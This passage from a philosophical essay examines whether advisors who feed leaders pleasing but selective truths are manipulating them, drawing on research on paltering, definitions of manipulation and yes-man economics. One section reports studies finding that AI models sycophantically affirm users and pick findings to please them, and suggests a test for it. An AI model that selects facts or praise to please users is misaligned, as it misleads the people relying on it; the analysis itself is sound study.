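Schauer and Zeckhauser suspect that palters do more harm in total than lies. Palters are harder to detect, and a palterer who is caught can claim that the listener misunderstood. They also work best where they are rare, so someone who misleads by selecting true facts, like a flatterer, does best among honest colleagues. Suppose 5 percent of the messages someone receives are palters. If they believe everything, they are fooled 5 percent of the time. If they reject everything suspicious, then in Schauer and Zeckhauser's example they wrongly dismiss true messages 9.5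 percent of the time. If palters rise to 10 percent, the figures become 10 and 9, and suspicion becomes the better policy, provided both mistakes are equally harmful.

Rogers and colleagues tested paltering in two pilot studies and six experiments, nearly all about buying and selling. In the most realistic one, 80 students each played the owner of a piece of land and negotiated face to face with a buyer who was secretly working for the researchers. The land was worth $36–44 million for ordinary housing but more than $60 million for commercial development. The higher the sale price, the more real money the students earned. Each student asked the buyer whether the land was for commercial use, which it was. Some buyers said so, and others falsely said they planned housing. The rest paltered with answers such as "We have only ever developed residential property before."

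| Buyer's answer | Average lowest price the seller would accept | Sellers who expected commercial use |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | $53.6 million | 92% |
| Palter | $46.5 million | 8% |
| Lie | $45.2 million | 3% |

The palter cost sellers about $7 million and the lie about $8 million. The difference was not statistically significant, though 80 participants could have been too few to detect a small one. Before the sellers learned the truth, they trusted all three kinds of buyer about equally. Afterward, they rated the truthful buyers 6.0 out of 7 for honesty, the palterers 3.0 and the liars 2.3.

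The palter worked even though these sellers knew that the buyer wanted a low price, which gave them reason to be suspicious, and the buyer's answer was bad news that they had no wish to believe. A leader who wants the canal and thinks of the advisor as an ally is presumably even easier to mislead, but the experiment didn't test that.

People who palter, or mislead with true statements, judge it more leniently than the people they mislead. When 98 pairs negotiated over similar land by online chat, buyers whom the researchers had told to palter rated their own honesty at 5.0 out of 7. The sellers, once they knew the facts, rated it at 2.8. In another experiment, 550 people imagined selling a car that had twice failed to start, with a real $1 bonus for a sale. Telling the truth gave a 30 percent chance of selling, paltering 60 percent and lying 80 percent. Among participants who chose between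 paltering and telling the truth, 71 percent paltered, while 55 percent of those who chose between lying and telling the truth lied. Participants were thus readier to palter than to lie, even though paltering was less likely to earn the bonus. An advisor who would never lie to a leader may feel similarly comfortable giving a selective briefing.

In the chat experiment, buyers told to palter made 16 percent more profit when they reached a deal, but 15 percent of their negotiations failed, compared with 2 percent for buyers told to be honest. When failed negotiations were included, the two groups earned about the same. Even so, 20 percent of the buyers told to be honest paltered.

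Rogers and colleagues also surveyed 184 executives on a negotiation course, of whom 52 percent said they paltered and 21 percent said they lied in at least some of their negotiations. Of the executives, 32 percent thought their palters were honest, and 5 percent thought their lies were. The survey calls for caution because Harvard revoked the tenure of Francesca Gino, one of the paper's five authors, in May 2025, according to GBH News' *In extremely rare move, Harvard revokes tenure and cuts ties* (2025). She had faced allegations of research fraud, which she denies, and she was still fighting Harvard in court in August 2026, as Ethier (2026) reported in *Francesca Gino Tells Court Harvard ‘Tries To Completely Sidestep’ The Central Question*. In Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, a web page on who handled the paper's data, three of her four co-authors say that this survey is the only part of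 the paper for which she helped collect data. The fourth doesn't know. Rogers has posted the survey data online.

The palterers in these experiments knew that they were creating a false belief. It is harder to say what is wrong when the advisor thinks the leader will end up with a true one. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, imagines Anna arguing with Bob about abortion. Anna holds a strong pro-choice view. She knows some facts about fetal development that she thinks are true but would mislead Bob, so she deliberately doesn't mention them. Breakey calls this *rational manipulation* and gives five conditions for it:

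1. The persuader aims to convince the listener of a thesis.
2. The persuader believes that the thesis is true and rationally justified.
3. The persuader knows of some true evidence that the listener might take as important evidence against the thesis.
4. The persuader deliberately leaves it out, out of concern that it could mislead the listener.
5. The listener has no compelling reason to expect the omission.

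Breakey counts only some omissions as suppression. Persuaders may put their best evidence first and, if time is short, leave out objections they consider weak. But in a long discussion or a series of meetings, they eventually get a chance to mention what they left out, and if they still don't, they are suppressing it. Mentioning it in the fine print, in the hope that nobody will notice, also counts as suppression.

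This makes it easier to judge an advisor who says there was only time for four findings. If the leader had only two minutes, an advisor who was prioritizing would surely have included the low summer water. One who chose the old riverbed instead was choosing by some standard other than importance. It also matters whether the advisor raises the missing findings at the next meeting.

Breakey has three objections to rational manipulation, all about autonomy. The first concerns consent. Listeners want to judge on all the evidence they would consider relevant, and the persuader's method works only while they don't know about it. He says it fails a "sunlight test". The second is that the persuader disrespects the listener as a thinker by working around a supposed weakness in the listener's reasoning instead of supplying the evidence and arguing about it. The third is that people are entitled to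 run their own lives, so even someone who reasons better than the listener has no right to take over the listener's judgment.

He accepts that the listener may gain a true belief. But the listener doesn't understand the case against that belief, so they may abandon it when the missing evidence appears, and may then stop trusting the persuader. He allows that good consequences might justify the method in rare, urgent, high-stakes cases.

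Breakey's persuader sincerely believes the thesis, but a flatterer may not care whether the canal works. A selector who doesn't care, or who thinks the canal will fail, doesn't meet the second condition and so isn't a rational manipulator in Breakey's sense. That doesn't excuse the selector. Breakey says that arguments outside his definition can still be wrong, and the selector can't use Anna's best defense, that she was leading Bob to what she believed was the truth.

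His objection about consent carries over, because the four-finding briefing works only if the leader takes it for a fair account. His objection about taking over someone's judgment fits less well, since the selector is helping the leader reach a conclusion the leader already favored, not imposing a different one. This may be why catering feels less intrusive than other ways of steering people. But Breakey points out that rational manipulation can also strengthen a belief the listener already holds. It is typically easier then, because the conversation looks cooperative.

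### Silence

Silence can mislead in the same way as praise. Suppose half of all plans have a fatal flaw. An honest advisor volunteers the flaw nine times out of ten, an avoider does so only one time in ten, and neither reports a flaw that isn't there. The honest advisor's silence should raise a leader's confidence that a plan is sound from 50 to 91 percent, while the avoider's should raise it only to 53. A leader who mistakes the avoider for an honest advisor will therefore be far too confident in the plan.

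An advisor who knew that the leader would read silence as approval can't easily claim to have communicated nothing. But a leader's misreading doesn't by itself create a duty to speak, and a person who owes the leader nothing may usually keep quiet. If the advisor has a duty to speak, it most likely comes from what the leader relies on the advisor to do.

In Breakey's discussion of doctors, a patient can expect a doctor to concentrate on the medical science. But because the doctor needs the patient's informed consent, the patient might also expect to hear anything the doctor believes would matter to the decision. A doctor who presses for one treatment and omits something the patient would care about may therefore be manipulating the patient. That can be true even if the patient never asked, since patients rely on doctors partly because they don't know what to ask.

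The same reasoning applies to the avoider. The leader asked an advisor for a briefing instead of reading the file. If the advisor answers only direct questions, the leader must already know what is in the file to know what to ask. A bank official whom the leader phones about the loan terms is in a different position. The leader relies on that official for the interest rate, and has no reason to take the official's silence about the river as a sign that it is deep enough in summer.

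The avoider has also answered some questions. By confirming that the loan is available and that the riverbed will save digging, the avoider seems to be reviewing the project's prospects, and the more thorough the answers are, the more the leader will assume they cover. Schauer and Zeckhauser note that American securities law penalizes "material" omissions, and that civil penalties for misrepresentation now extend to half-truths and nondisclosure. As a rough test, an omission is material if disclosing the missing fact would have changed the decision, as it would have here.

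Ordinary people seem to feel some of this duty even toward strangers. In their last experiment, Rogers and colleagues asked 255 people to imagine selling a car with engine trouble after paltering to the buyer that it drove smoothly and had started in freezing weather. When the buyer had asked about the engine, participants rated their obligation to say something about it, and the buyer's expectation that they would, at 5.4 out of 7 on average. The average was 5.0 when the buyer had asked only about dents. These sellers had already said something misleading, so the result may not hold for pure silence. People also don't always act on such obligations. In an earlier simulation by Schweitzer and Croson, which Rogers and colleagues cite, sellers of a computer with a faulty hard drive never mentioned the fault to buyers who asked no direct question.

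The duty has limits. Breakey doesn't think it's manipulative to leave out something the listener already knows, so the advisor needn't repeat what the engineer told the leader yesterday. An advisor who volunteered every doubt would soon become useless. A leader can also narrow the role, for instance by telling the advisor to cover the finances and leave the river to the engineer. The advisor may then stay quiet about the river, as long as the engineer is going to brief the leader. If the advisor learns that the engineer is away and nobody else will mention the river, keeping to the finances starts to look like an excuse for staying silent.

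### Tact, politeness, bullshit and advocacy

Several respectable or half-respectable ways of talking resemble catering, and an advisor accused of catering may claim to have been doing one of them.

Tact is the closest to avoidance. Eylon and Heyd describe it as leaving things unsaid to spare someone embarrassment, and they say that a tactful person respects the other's self-image while a flatterer exploits it. Both depend on the other person not noticing. Suppose the leader tells the cabinet that the river runs high all year, and the advisor, who knows this is false, does not correct the leader in front of colleagues. This is tact if the cabinet votes next week and the advisor explains in private before then. If the cabinet votes that afternoon, the same silence, kept for the same kind reason, lets it approve the canal on a false belief. I would call that avoidance, because the advisor has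 put the leader's comfort ahead of a fact that the decision depends on.

Politeness differs from flattery because everyone knows it is conventional. Eylon and Heyd say that praise which the listener takes for mere politeness doesn't work as flattery. Schauer and Zeckhauser make a similar point about inflated letters of recommendation, which deceive nobody because readers know how to decode them. But the listener has to know the convention. Suppose every memo in the ministry begins by thanking the leader for a "thoughtful proposal", including memos that go on to reject it. A leader who took office last week may read the phrase as support. An advisor who writes it out of habit is being polite, but begins to cater if they notice the misunderstanding and don't correct it because the leader seems so pleased.

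The philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined bullshit as talk by someone who doesn't care whether it is true. Liars do care, because they have to keep track of the truth to hide it. A careful selector has checked that all four findings are accurate, so isn't bullshitting about the individual findings. The case is harder when an advisor hasn't opened the file and passes on four favorable points from the mine owners' lobbyist because the leader will enjoy them. This advisor is both catering and bullshitting, even if all four points are true and the leader hears exactly what the careful selector would have said. The leader is still worse off in one respect, because this advisor, unlike the careful selector, can't answer if asked what evidence the file contains against the canal.

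Open advocates who leave out contrary evidence usually manipulate nobody, because their listeners expect them to. This is the point of Breakey's fifth condition. A barrister, a salesperson or a politician defending a policy may present one side, though they still shouldn't lie, and listeners know to look elsewhere for the other. Problems arise when one person has two roles. Breakey's example is a best friend who sells cars. You might expect the friendship to come first and your friend to tell you frankly about anything that matters to your purchase, while your friend might think the usual norms of selling apply. A transport minister who is also the leader's oldest confidant is in the same position. In cabinet, everyone expects the minister to argue for the canal. But if the leader asks over dinner, "What do you really think?", and the minister repeats the four favorable findings, the leader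 has good reason to take them for a friend's whole opinion.

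## Whether catering is manipulation

A minister who answers a friend's private question with four favorable findings misleads the friend. Whether this is also manipulation depends on the definition, and philosophers have proposed several incompatible ones. They built most of them around advertising, guilt trips and online platforms, so applying them to the selector, the validator and the avoider takes some interpretation.

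### Bypassing reason and hidden influence

An old idea is that manipulators bypass their targets' reasoning. Taken literally, this describes hypnosis and subliminal advertising, at least as films portray them, and little else. In *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, Gorin (2014) describes a candidate who privately doubts that God exists but quotes Scripture to win religious conservatives. The tactic depends on the voters' reasoning, because they have to infer that the candidate is like them and treat that as a reason to vote for him. None of the three advisors literally bypasses the leader's reasoning either. A leader who hears four favorable findings and becomes 94 percent sure of success has reasoned quite well from them.

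Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, offer a more usable version. They define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decision by exploiting vulnerabilities in how they decide. An influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily notice it by trying to work out what was affecting the decision. The vulnerabilities include biases that nearly everyone has and a person's particular hopes and fears. AI researchers still use this idea. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes manipulation as exploiting vulnerabilities in people's judgment, often covertly.

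The selector fits this definition fairly well. The leader hears the four findings but doesn't know how the selector chose them, and the leader's wish for a canal is the vulnerability. The validator praises openly and hides only a motive. But Susser and colleagues count playing on someone's desires as manipulation while the person isn't conscious of the strategy, so the validator probably qualifies if the leader takes the praise for a spontaneous judgment. The avoider is a doubtful case because this advisor answers questions truthfully. The influence is easy to discover, but only if the leader thinks to ask "Will it pay for itself?"

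The main counterexamples are tactics that everyone can see. Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation* discusses Janice, who has booked a trip to New York. Her father keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear, until she feels so guilty that she cancels. Susser and colleagues suspect that people who use such tactics are usually trying to hide them and failing. They add that a person who knows about an influence can take it into account when deciding. That reply works badly for another of Klenk's examples, taken from Gorin. A worker is competing for promotion with a recovering alcoholic. He drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and praises drunkenness, and makes no secret of why. She relapses and loses the promotion, even though she knows what he is doing.

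### Trickery and pressure

The philosopher Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulation is trying to get someone's beliefs, desires or emotions to fall short of the norms that govern them. Klenk explains in *Interpersonal Manipulation* that the relevant norms are the ones the manipulator thinks apply to the target. A liar fits this definition because they try to produce a belief they think is false. So does someone who stirs up anger they consider unwarranted, or draws attention to something they know matters less.

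On this definition, whether catering is manipulation depends on what the advisor believes. A selector who knows that the canal will fail is trying to give the leader a belief that the selector thinks is false. This is true even if the selector only wants to please the leader, because the leader is pleased by the false belief that the canal is likely to succeed. A selector who expects the canal to succeed isn't tricking the leader into believing it, but may still be directing attention to the old riverbed while knowing that the low summer water matters more.

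The validator's praise pleases the leader directly, whatever the leader then concludes about the canal, so a validator who means the praise isn't tricking the leader. The avoider leaves a bad belief in place without trying to create one, and Noggle's wording doesn't settle whether that counts as manipulation.

Nagging and peer pressure are a problem for the trickery account because their targets may have no false beliefs. Some writers therefore treat manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. In an example from the medical ethicists Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, a patient takes a drug to protect the relationship with a doctor who has made it clear that a refusal would be upsetting. Most of these writers think pressure is only one form of manipulation. A definition based on pressure alone would miss Shakespeare's Iago, who ruins Othello largely by planting suspicions.

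None of the three advisors penalizes the leader for disagreeing, and at most courts the leader puts pressure on the advisors instead. A validator whose warmth the leader has come to need might be an exception. If the validator becomes colder whenever the leader expresses doubt, the leader suffers for doubting, as the patient did for refusing the drug.

### Good reasons and indifference

All these advisors say only true things, and the selector's four findings really are reasons to build a canal. Gorin argues that someone can still manipulate by giving good reasons. The philosopher Claudia Mills had written that manipulators treat reasons as levers, and that a bad reason can work as well as a good one. Gorin points out that the reverse is also true, so a manipulator who cares only about results will use good reasons whenever they are more effective.

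In one of Gorin's examples, a man plans to tell you an enormous lie in two months. To earn your trust, he gives you sensible advice and sound arguments until then, but he has to leave the country before he can tell the lie. Gorin thinks he was manipulating you the whole time, even though his advice was good and you had good reason to trust him. In another example, a presidential candidate cares only about global warming. She adopts popular positions on everything else purely to get elected, and argues for them well. The positions are also correct. Gorin thinks she has still manipulated the people who vote for her because of them, even though they are acting on good reasons.

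If Gorin is right, an advisor can't refute a charge of manipulation by showing that every finding was true and relevant, or even that the leader made the right decision. But both of Gorin's examples include a secret plan, which may be what makes them manipulative. Klenk describes a case without one, in which a politician gives voters good arguments for protecting the environment because they win votes, although she doesn't care about the environment. Klenk calls this manipulation, though others might call it mere insincerity. An advisor who caters by telling the truth is often more like this politician than like the man with the planned lie, because the advisor may have no secret plan.

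Klenk's own definition covers all three cases. Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, defines manipulation as influence that aims at some goal through a method not chosen in order to reveal reasons to the target. Revealing reasons means helping people to act, think or feel in ways that their reasons support, because they recognize those reasons. A picture or a display of emotion can do this, as an argument can. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk suggests asking whether the influencer would have switched methods if this one had not revealed reasons. An honest persuader would have switched, while a manipulator would have kept using the method as long as it worked. Klenk calls the manipulator's attitude indifference, and it requires no wish to harm or deceive.

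The selector clearly manipulates the leader under Klenk's definition, because they chose findings for being pleasant without regard to how informative they were. A validator who chooses praise for its effect is also manipulating the leader, as is an avoider who stays silent to keep the leader cheerful. But the definition requires influence with a goal, and an avoider who loses their nerve may not be trying to influence anyone.

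This definition may include too much. A man who wears a suit to a job interview chooses it for its effect, and it reveals almost nothing about what he is usually like. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, uses this example against a rival view that counts any influence between persuasion and coercion as manipulation. His own definition seems to include the suit too. He could accept that, because he thinks lovers often manipulate each other legitimately. But if wearing a suit counts as manipulation, calling an advisor manipulative is a much milder criticism.

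### The verdicts side by side

| Account | Selector | Validator | Avoider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason, taken literally | No | No | No |
| Hidden influence | Yes, unless the leader could easily find out | Yes, if the leader misses the motive | Doubtful, since one question would expose it |
| Trickery | Yes, if the selector knows better | Only if the validator thinks the praise undeserved | Unclear |
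| Pressure | No | Only if the leader fears losing the approval | No |
| Indifference | Yes | Yes, if chosen for its effect | Yes, if meant to keep the leader content |

The case for calling catering manipulation is strongest for the selector. Whether the validator and the avoider are manipulative depends mostly on motives and beliefs that a transcript of the briefing wouldn't show.

Some philosophers conclude from disagreements like these that nobody can define manipulation exactly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation, Shlomo Cohen treats it as a matter of degree. An influence is more manipulative the more it has features such as exploiting psychological weaknesses, being hard to see through, having effects the target doesn't want, and departing from what people expect in the situation. The selector's briefing has all four to some extent, while the validator's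 praise departs less from expectations, since people expect some warmth from colleagues. Anne Barnhill recommends setting the definition aside for many practical purposes and asking which feature of the influence provoked the complaint, and whether influence with that feature is a problem.

### An argument that catering is manipulation

Following Barnhill's advice, one can state the complaint about catering without a full definition:

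1. The advice changes the principal's belief, or hardens it.
2. The advisor chose the advice because it would please.
3. The principal takes it as chosen because it informs.
4. Influencing someone in this way is manipulation.

If all four are true of an advisor, that advisor manipulates. This argument allows for other ways to manipulate, such as nagging and guilt trips.

One objection to the claim about belief is that manipulators bend people's wills, whereas a caterer goes along with what the leader already wants. The political theorist Robert Goodin defined manipulation as power exercised deceptively and against the target's "putative will". Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, explains that will as the decision the target would have made without the manipulation. The leader would have dropped the canal after a full briefing, so by that comparison the selector did bend the leader's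 will. But if the selector had been absent, the leader might have built the canal anyway out of enthusiasm.

A better reply is that manipulation doesn't have to oppose what the target wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the example of a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back. A friend who uses a manipulative tactic to keep her to her decision is manipulating her, even though the tactic only strengthens a choice she made herself. If the leader was already certain and the briefing made no difference, the advisor at most tried to manipulate.

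One objection to the claim about motive is that an advisor who wants to be liked may not want to steer the leader, or even care what the leader does about the canal. But the philosopher Marcia Baron argues that a person can manipulate someone by trying to get them to do what the manipulator wants while being reckless about how. This advisor wants a promotion, or just a smile, and uses good news to get it without considering how the news will affect the decision. Baron adds that the manipulator needn't be aware of having this aim.

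Kate Manne makes a similar point with Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. Joan is plausibly trying to manipulate them into feeling guilty without consciously intending to. These replies fit the selector and the validator, but they are less convincing for an avoider who only dreads unpleasantness.

How the principal takes the advice is also open to dispute. Leaders of governments know that subordinates tell them agreeable things, but that is different from knowing that this briefing leaves out six findings, and a leader who asks for a briefing has shown that they want information. Some leaders do treat everything an advisor says as salesmanship, and in their case the claim is false and the argument doesn't apply. The advisor may still be manipulating them in some other way, like the worker who openly tempted his colleague to drink.

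The last premise seems too broad. Suppose a teacher explains probability with football examples because her students love football. Their beliefs change, she chose the examples because they please her students, and the students assume she chose them because they explain the subject well. But we wouldn't call her a manipulator, because she would drop an example that taught the wrong lesson. She uses her students' tastes only to choose among examples that teach equally well.

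The premise about motive therefore needs the further condition that the advisor chose the advice because it would please the leader, and would have chosen it whether or not it was informative. This is close to Klenk's test. An advisor who mentions the cheap loan first to put the leader at ease, and then explains about the river, is like the teacher, and the amended argument rightly does not apply to that advisor.

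The amended argument is persuasive about the selector, but defenders of the trickery account can still reply that an advisor who honestly expects the canal to work, but cares more about being liked than about informing the leader, is careless rather than manipulative. Part of this disagreement is about what "manipulative" means. Both sides can agree that the leader relied on the advisor to choose facts that would inform him, while the advisor chose them mainly to be liked, which is most of what someone who depends on advice has to complain about.

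### An advisor who sincerely agrees

Suppose the advisor likes the canal as much as the leader does. AI models, likewise, sometimes agree with a user because the user is right. To distinguish this from sycophancy, *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) first asks the model the question neutrally. If the model answers correctly then but later repeats a user's false claim, its agreement is sycophantic. The equivalent test for a human advisor is to ask what they would have recommended before learning what the leader wanted. An advisor who would have recommended the canal anyway isn't catering by recommending it now.

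This tests the advisor's conclusion, not the choice of findings. An advisor can sincerely favor the canal and still leave out the six bad findings to avoid spoiling a good meeting. On the trickery account, this advisor probably isn't manipulating the leader into believing in the canal, but may be manipulating the leader into ignoring the river. On the indifference account, the advisor is manipulating the leader, whether sincere or not. Breakey's rational manipulator, who withholds evidence to promote a conclusion he believes, is also sincere.

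An advisor whose opinions have drifted toward the leader's over the years is harder to judge. This advisor now starts from what the leader would like, so there may no longer be a neutral starting point to compare the advice with. If the advisor lays out all ten findings and argues honestly for the canal, it is hard to see manipulation on any of the accounts. The advice may still be of little use, because the leader is hearing their own opinion from someone else.

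### A leader who asks for one side

A leader who asks only for arguments in favor of the canal knows that the list will be one-sided. The argument above doesn't apply, because the leader doesn't mistake the four findings for a fair account. The advisor has neither tricked the leader nor hidden anything, so the advice isn't manipulation on either the trickery or the hidden-influence account.

Here the leader's consent means there is no manipulation. Consent might also make manipulation acceptable without removing it. Klenk mentions people who willingly adopt a digital health assistant that uses effective but manipulative tactics on them. He leaves open whether that is legitimate.

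Consent has limits in either case. Suppose the leader asks for the four findings for a speech in parliament on Tuesday, then on Thursday uses the same sheet to decide whether to sign the construction contract. The advisor can see that the leader is now treating speech material as a briefing. If the advisor keeps quiet because the leader seems happy, the original request is no longer much of a defense.

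Standing orders are harder to judge. A leader who says "only bring me good news" knows that some bad news exists, but may imagine delays and complaints from mayors rather than a river too low for the locks to work. People can choose not to hear things, as patients sometimes do. But an order from a leader who had no idea how bad the news could get probably doesn't cover news this bad. A decent advisor would at least say that there is something the leader would want to make an exception for.

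### A leader who sees through flattery and enjoys it

Some leaders know that the validator praises everything and keep the validator around because they enjoy the praise. On the hidden-influence account, praise that the leader sees through is at most a failed attempt at manipulation. If the leader discounts it completely, the leader's estimate of the chance of success stays at 20 percent.

The praise may still affect the decision. A leader can know that the canal has a 20 percent chance of success and that the praise is worthless, and still build the canal because overruling experts feels so good. This case resembles that of the recovering alcoholic, who also understood what was happening. Noggle later revised his account to cover such cases. He now defines manipulation as getting someone to make a mistake, and he counts acting against one's own better judgment as a mistake, as well as holding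 a false belief. On that view, the validator could manipulate this leader even though the leader sees what is happening.

The leader is partly to blame for hiring the validator to do this. Klenk complains that the hidden-influence view puts too much of the burden on victims. If manipulation disappears once people notice it, the natural remedy is to tell victims to be more alert, whereas Klenk thinks it would be better to control the manipulators. His complaint is less persuasive when the victim is a head of government who could dismiss the validator at any time. But the leader's complicity mainly affects how much sympathy the leader deserves, and it doesn't excuse an advisor who meant the praise to determine the decision.

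### Catering for the leader's own good

A leader who has lost an important vote might be too miserable to decide anything until an advisor spends a morning talking about the government's real successes. Gorin describes a doctor who does something similar, presenting statistics to a severely depressed patient in whichever way will lead the patient to the choice that the patient's own considered judgment supports. Gorin thinks the doctor manipulates the patient but does nothing even slightly wrong, because the patient isn't responding well enough to reasons and the choice is good from the patient's own point of view.

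Gorin points out that cases like this are a problem for Noggle's 1996 definition, because the doctor is steering the patient toward something the doctor considers right. One solution is to consider how people reach a decision as well as what they decide. Massimo Renzo holds that manipulators intentionally interfere with people's efforts to respond to their reasons, and that this includes getting them to do the right thing for the wrong reason. He also thinks that manipulating people for their own good still imposes an end on them, because it doesn't leave them free to choose whether and how to pursue it.

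Few advisors who cater out of kindness can cite the depressed patient as a precedent, because a leader who merely hates bad news can still respond to it. Most are more like Rasmussin, another of Gorin's doctors. His ninety-year-old patient demands an expensive treatment that he does not intend to give her. To avoid hurting her, he tells her that 10 percent of patients don't survive it, rather than that 90 percent do. She "refuses" the treatment and still likes him.

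Rasmussin's statistic is accurate and his motive is partly kind, but he also spares himself an argument, and his patient never learns that he had already made the decision. An advisor who hides the canal's prospects to protect the leader's feelings may likewise be protecting a friendship. Unlike Rasmussin's patient, the leader has the power to decide, so the advisor's kindness also leaves the public with a canal that doesn't work.

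### An AI model with no evident intention

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 leading AI models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than humans did, even when users described deception or illegal acts. Suppose a leader gives such a model the canal file, says how exciting the project is, and gets back the four favorable findings.

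Susser and colleagues require that a manipulator influence someone intentionally, and Noggle's 1996 definition requires an attempt. It isn't clear that a model can do either. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that there is no strong evidence that these systems have the intentionality or forms of agency people sometimes attribute to them. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) notes that the historical idea of sycophancy, calculated insincerity for personal gain, assumes human agency and motives. The model therefore probably isn't manipulating the leader on accounts that require intent.

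Many people find that hard to accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a hypothetical algorithm that tries out different notifications and layouts and keeps whichever ones get users to do something, such as vote for a candidate. It might well end up using tactics that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. Some philosophers say that such systems manipulate in a looser sense, or that their influence is merely "manipulation-like".

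Another approach is to look for the intent outside the AI system. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025), on the European Union's AI law, suggests that one could impute an intention to a system from its designers' intentions, the product's purpose, the user's intentions, or the foreseeable effects. In the canal briefing, most of these don't supply an intent to manipulate. The designers presumably didn't want to mislead heads of government, and they sold the product as a helpful assistant. The user is the leader, so if the intent came from the user, the leader would be manipulating themselves.

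Appealing to foreseeable effects is more promising, because developers know that models tend to agree with people. But failing to prevent a foreseeable effect is closer to negligence than to intent. It supports blaming a developer who took too little care, even if the model has no intentions.

Klenk judges whether an influence is manipulative by the function it serves, so nobody has to intend the manipulation. YouTube's "watch next" suggestions serve to keep people watching, whether or not anyone meant a particular person to see a particular video. If training rewarded a model for replies that users liked, then part of the function of its choice of findings is to please users. If users liked only informative replies, revealing reasons would be part of the function too. But users also like agreement, so a reply can please them without revealing reasons.

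Klenk suggests detecting indifference by comparing a system's output with what it would have produced if the aim had been to reveal reasons. In the canal case, someone could give the model the file and ask for whatever matters most to the decision, then give it the same file with the leader's enthusiasm attached. If the low summer water appears only in the first briefing, that suggests the model is choosing findings to please. Passing this test wouldn't show that the model avoids unearned praise. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) points out that agreement and praise can occur separately, and cites evidence that different internal mechanisms produce them.

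Klenk admits that his account might make every generative AI system manipulative, so the label would no longer separate legitimate uses from illegitimate ones. Comparing briefings would help, because some models could pass and others fail. An account that requires intent also has a drawback, since it treats two identical briefings differently although they affect the leader in the same way. Intent matters little for protecting the leader but a great deal for assigning blame. In that case, the people to examine are those who built the model and those who let a leader rely on it without testing it.

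### Why manipulative advice may not be wrong, and wrong advice may not be manipulative

An advisor who manipulates a leader hasn't necessarily acted wrongly, and neither has the interrogator who manipulates someone to find a bomb. Cohen goes further and denies that manipulation is typically bad. He thinks soothing someone's insecurities to make a conversation go smoothly is manipulation, and sees nothing wrong with it. The advisor who cheered up the miserable leader is a plausible example of harmless manipulation.

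Patricia Greenspan suggests that manipulation is wrong when it violates the terms of the relationship between the two people. This idea applies well to advisors, because their relationships with leaders often have explicit terms. A speechwriter can emphasize the four good findings without violating those terms, but an official giving a briefing can't.

Sophie Gibert argues, more radically, that manipulation is never wrong simply because it is manipulation, and that when it is wrong, the manipulator has infringed some other right. If she is correct, we could skip defining manipulation and ask whether the leader had a right to hear the other six findings. A leader who asked an official for a briefing surely did. Critics reply that Gibert still has to show both that every clearly wrong case of manipulation infringes some right and that we have independent grounds for believing in that right.

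Advice can also be wrong without being manipulative. An essay on ArcaMax gives the example of a general who asks whether an infantry division is ready for combat. Telling the general what he would like to hear could lead to a dangerous decision, whatever the subordinate's motive. An avoider who knew the canal would fail and kept quiet only out of fear may not have been trying to influence the leader at all. That avoider is not clearly a manipulator under any of the accounts above, but still failed to do the job.

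## Why advisors please the powerful

Advisors who keep quiet out of fear are responding to the leader's power to decide whom to promote, consult again and believe. Economists have worked out when an advisor who cares about these decisions will tell the truth. In most of their models, the leader sincerely wants accurate advice but still rewards agreement, so even a leader who isn't vain can give advisors a reason to please.

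Most of these models also let the advisor lie. An advisor who says only true things has fewer options, but the same incentives affect which true things they pick.

### Pay that depends on the boss's opinion

Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, studied firms that have to judge their workers subjectively. *Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, explains the model. A boss wants to estimate a number. A worker can take a reading of it, which is more accurate the harder the worker tries, and the boss has a rougher reading of their own. If nobody will ever learn the true number, the boss can only check the worker's effort by comparing the two readings. A careful worker's reading will usually be closer to the boss's than a careless worker's, so the boss pays workers for matching the boss's reading closely.

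Trying to match the boss's reading does no harm while the worker knows nothing about it, because the worker's own reading is then the best guess. It starts to do harm when the worker picks up a hint of what the boss's reading is.

Suppose the number is the canal's future traffic in millions of tonnes a year. The advisor's reading is 10, with an error variance (average squared error) of 1. The leader's reading has an error variance of 4. The advisor hasn't seen the leader's reading, but a remark from the leader's private secretary suggests that it is 20. Such remarks estimate the leader's reading with an error variance of 5. The errors are independent, and nobody knows anything else about the traffic.

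The advisor now has two ways to predict the leader's reading. The advisor's own reading predicts 10, with an error variance of 1 + 4 = 5, because both readings contain errors. The secretary's remark predicts 20, also with a variance of 5. The two are equally reliable, so the best prediction is their average, and an advisor whose pay depends on being close to the leader's reading reports 15. The advisor's real estimate of the traffic, however, is 11. As evidence about the traffic, the remark has a variance of 4 + 5 = 9, compared with 1 for the advisor's own reading, so it gets only a tenth of the weight.

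The better the hint, the less the report contains of what the advisor found out:

| Error variance of the hint | Advisor's report |
|---|---|
| No hint | 10 |
| 45 | 11 |
| 5 | 15 |
| 1.25 | 18 |
| 0 (the advisor knows the leader's reading) | 20 |

If the leader's reading really is 20, an honest report of 10 should bring the leader down to 12. A leader who hears 15 and takes it for an honest reading comes down only to 16. A leader who knows what the advisor is doing can undo only some of the damage, because the leader doesn't know exactly what the secretary said. The error variance of the leader's final estimate is 4 with no advisor, 0.8 with an honest report, and 2.4 with the yes-man's report decoded as well as possible, so the yes-man reduces it by half as much as an honest advisor would.

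An advisor who never lies can't present 15 as their own reading. But large projects usually come with several forecasts, and it may be true that the consultants' high-growth case gives 15.

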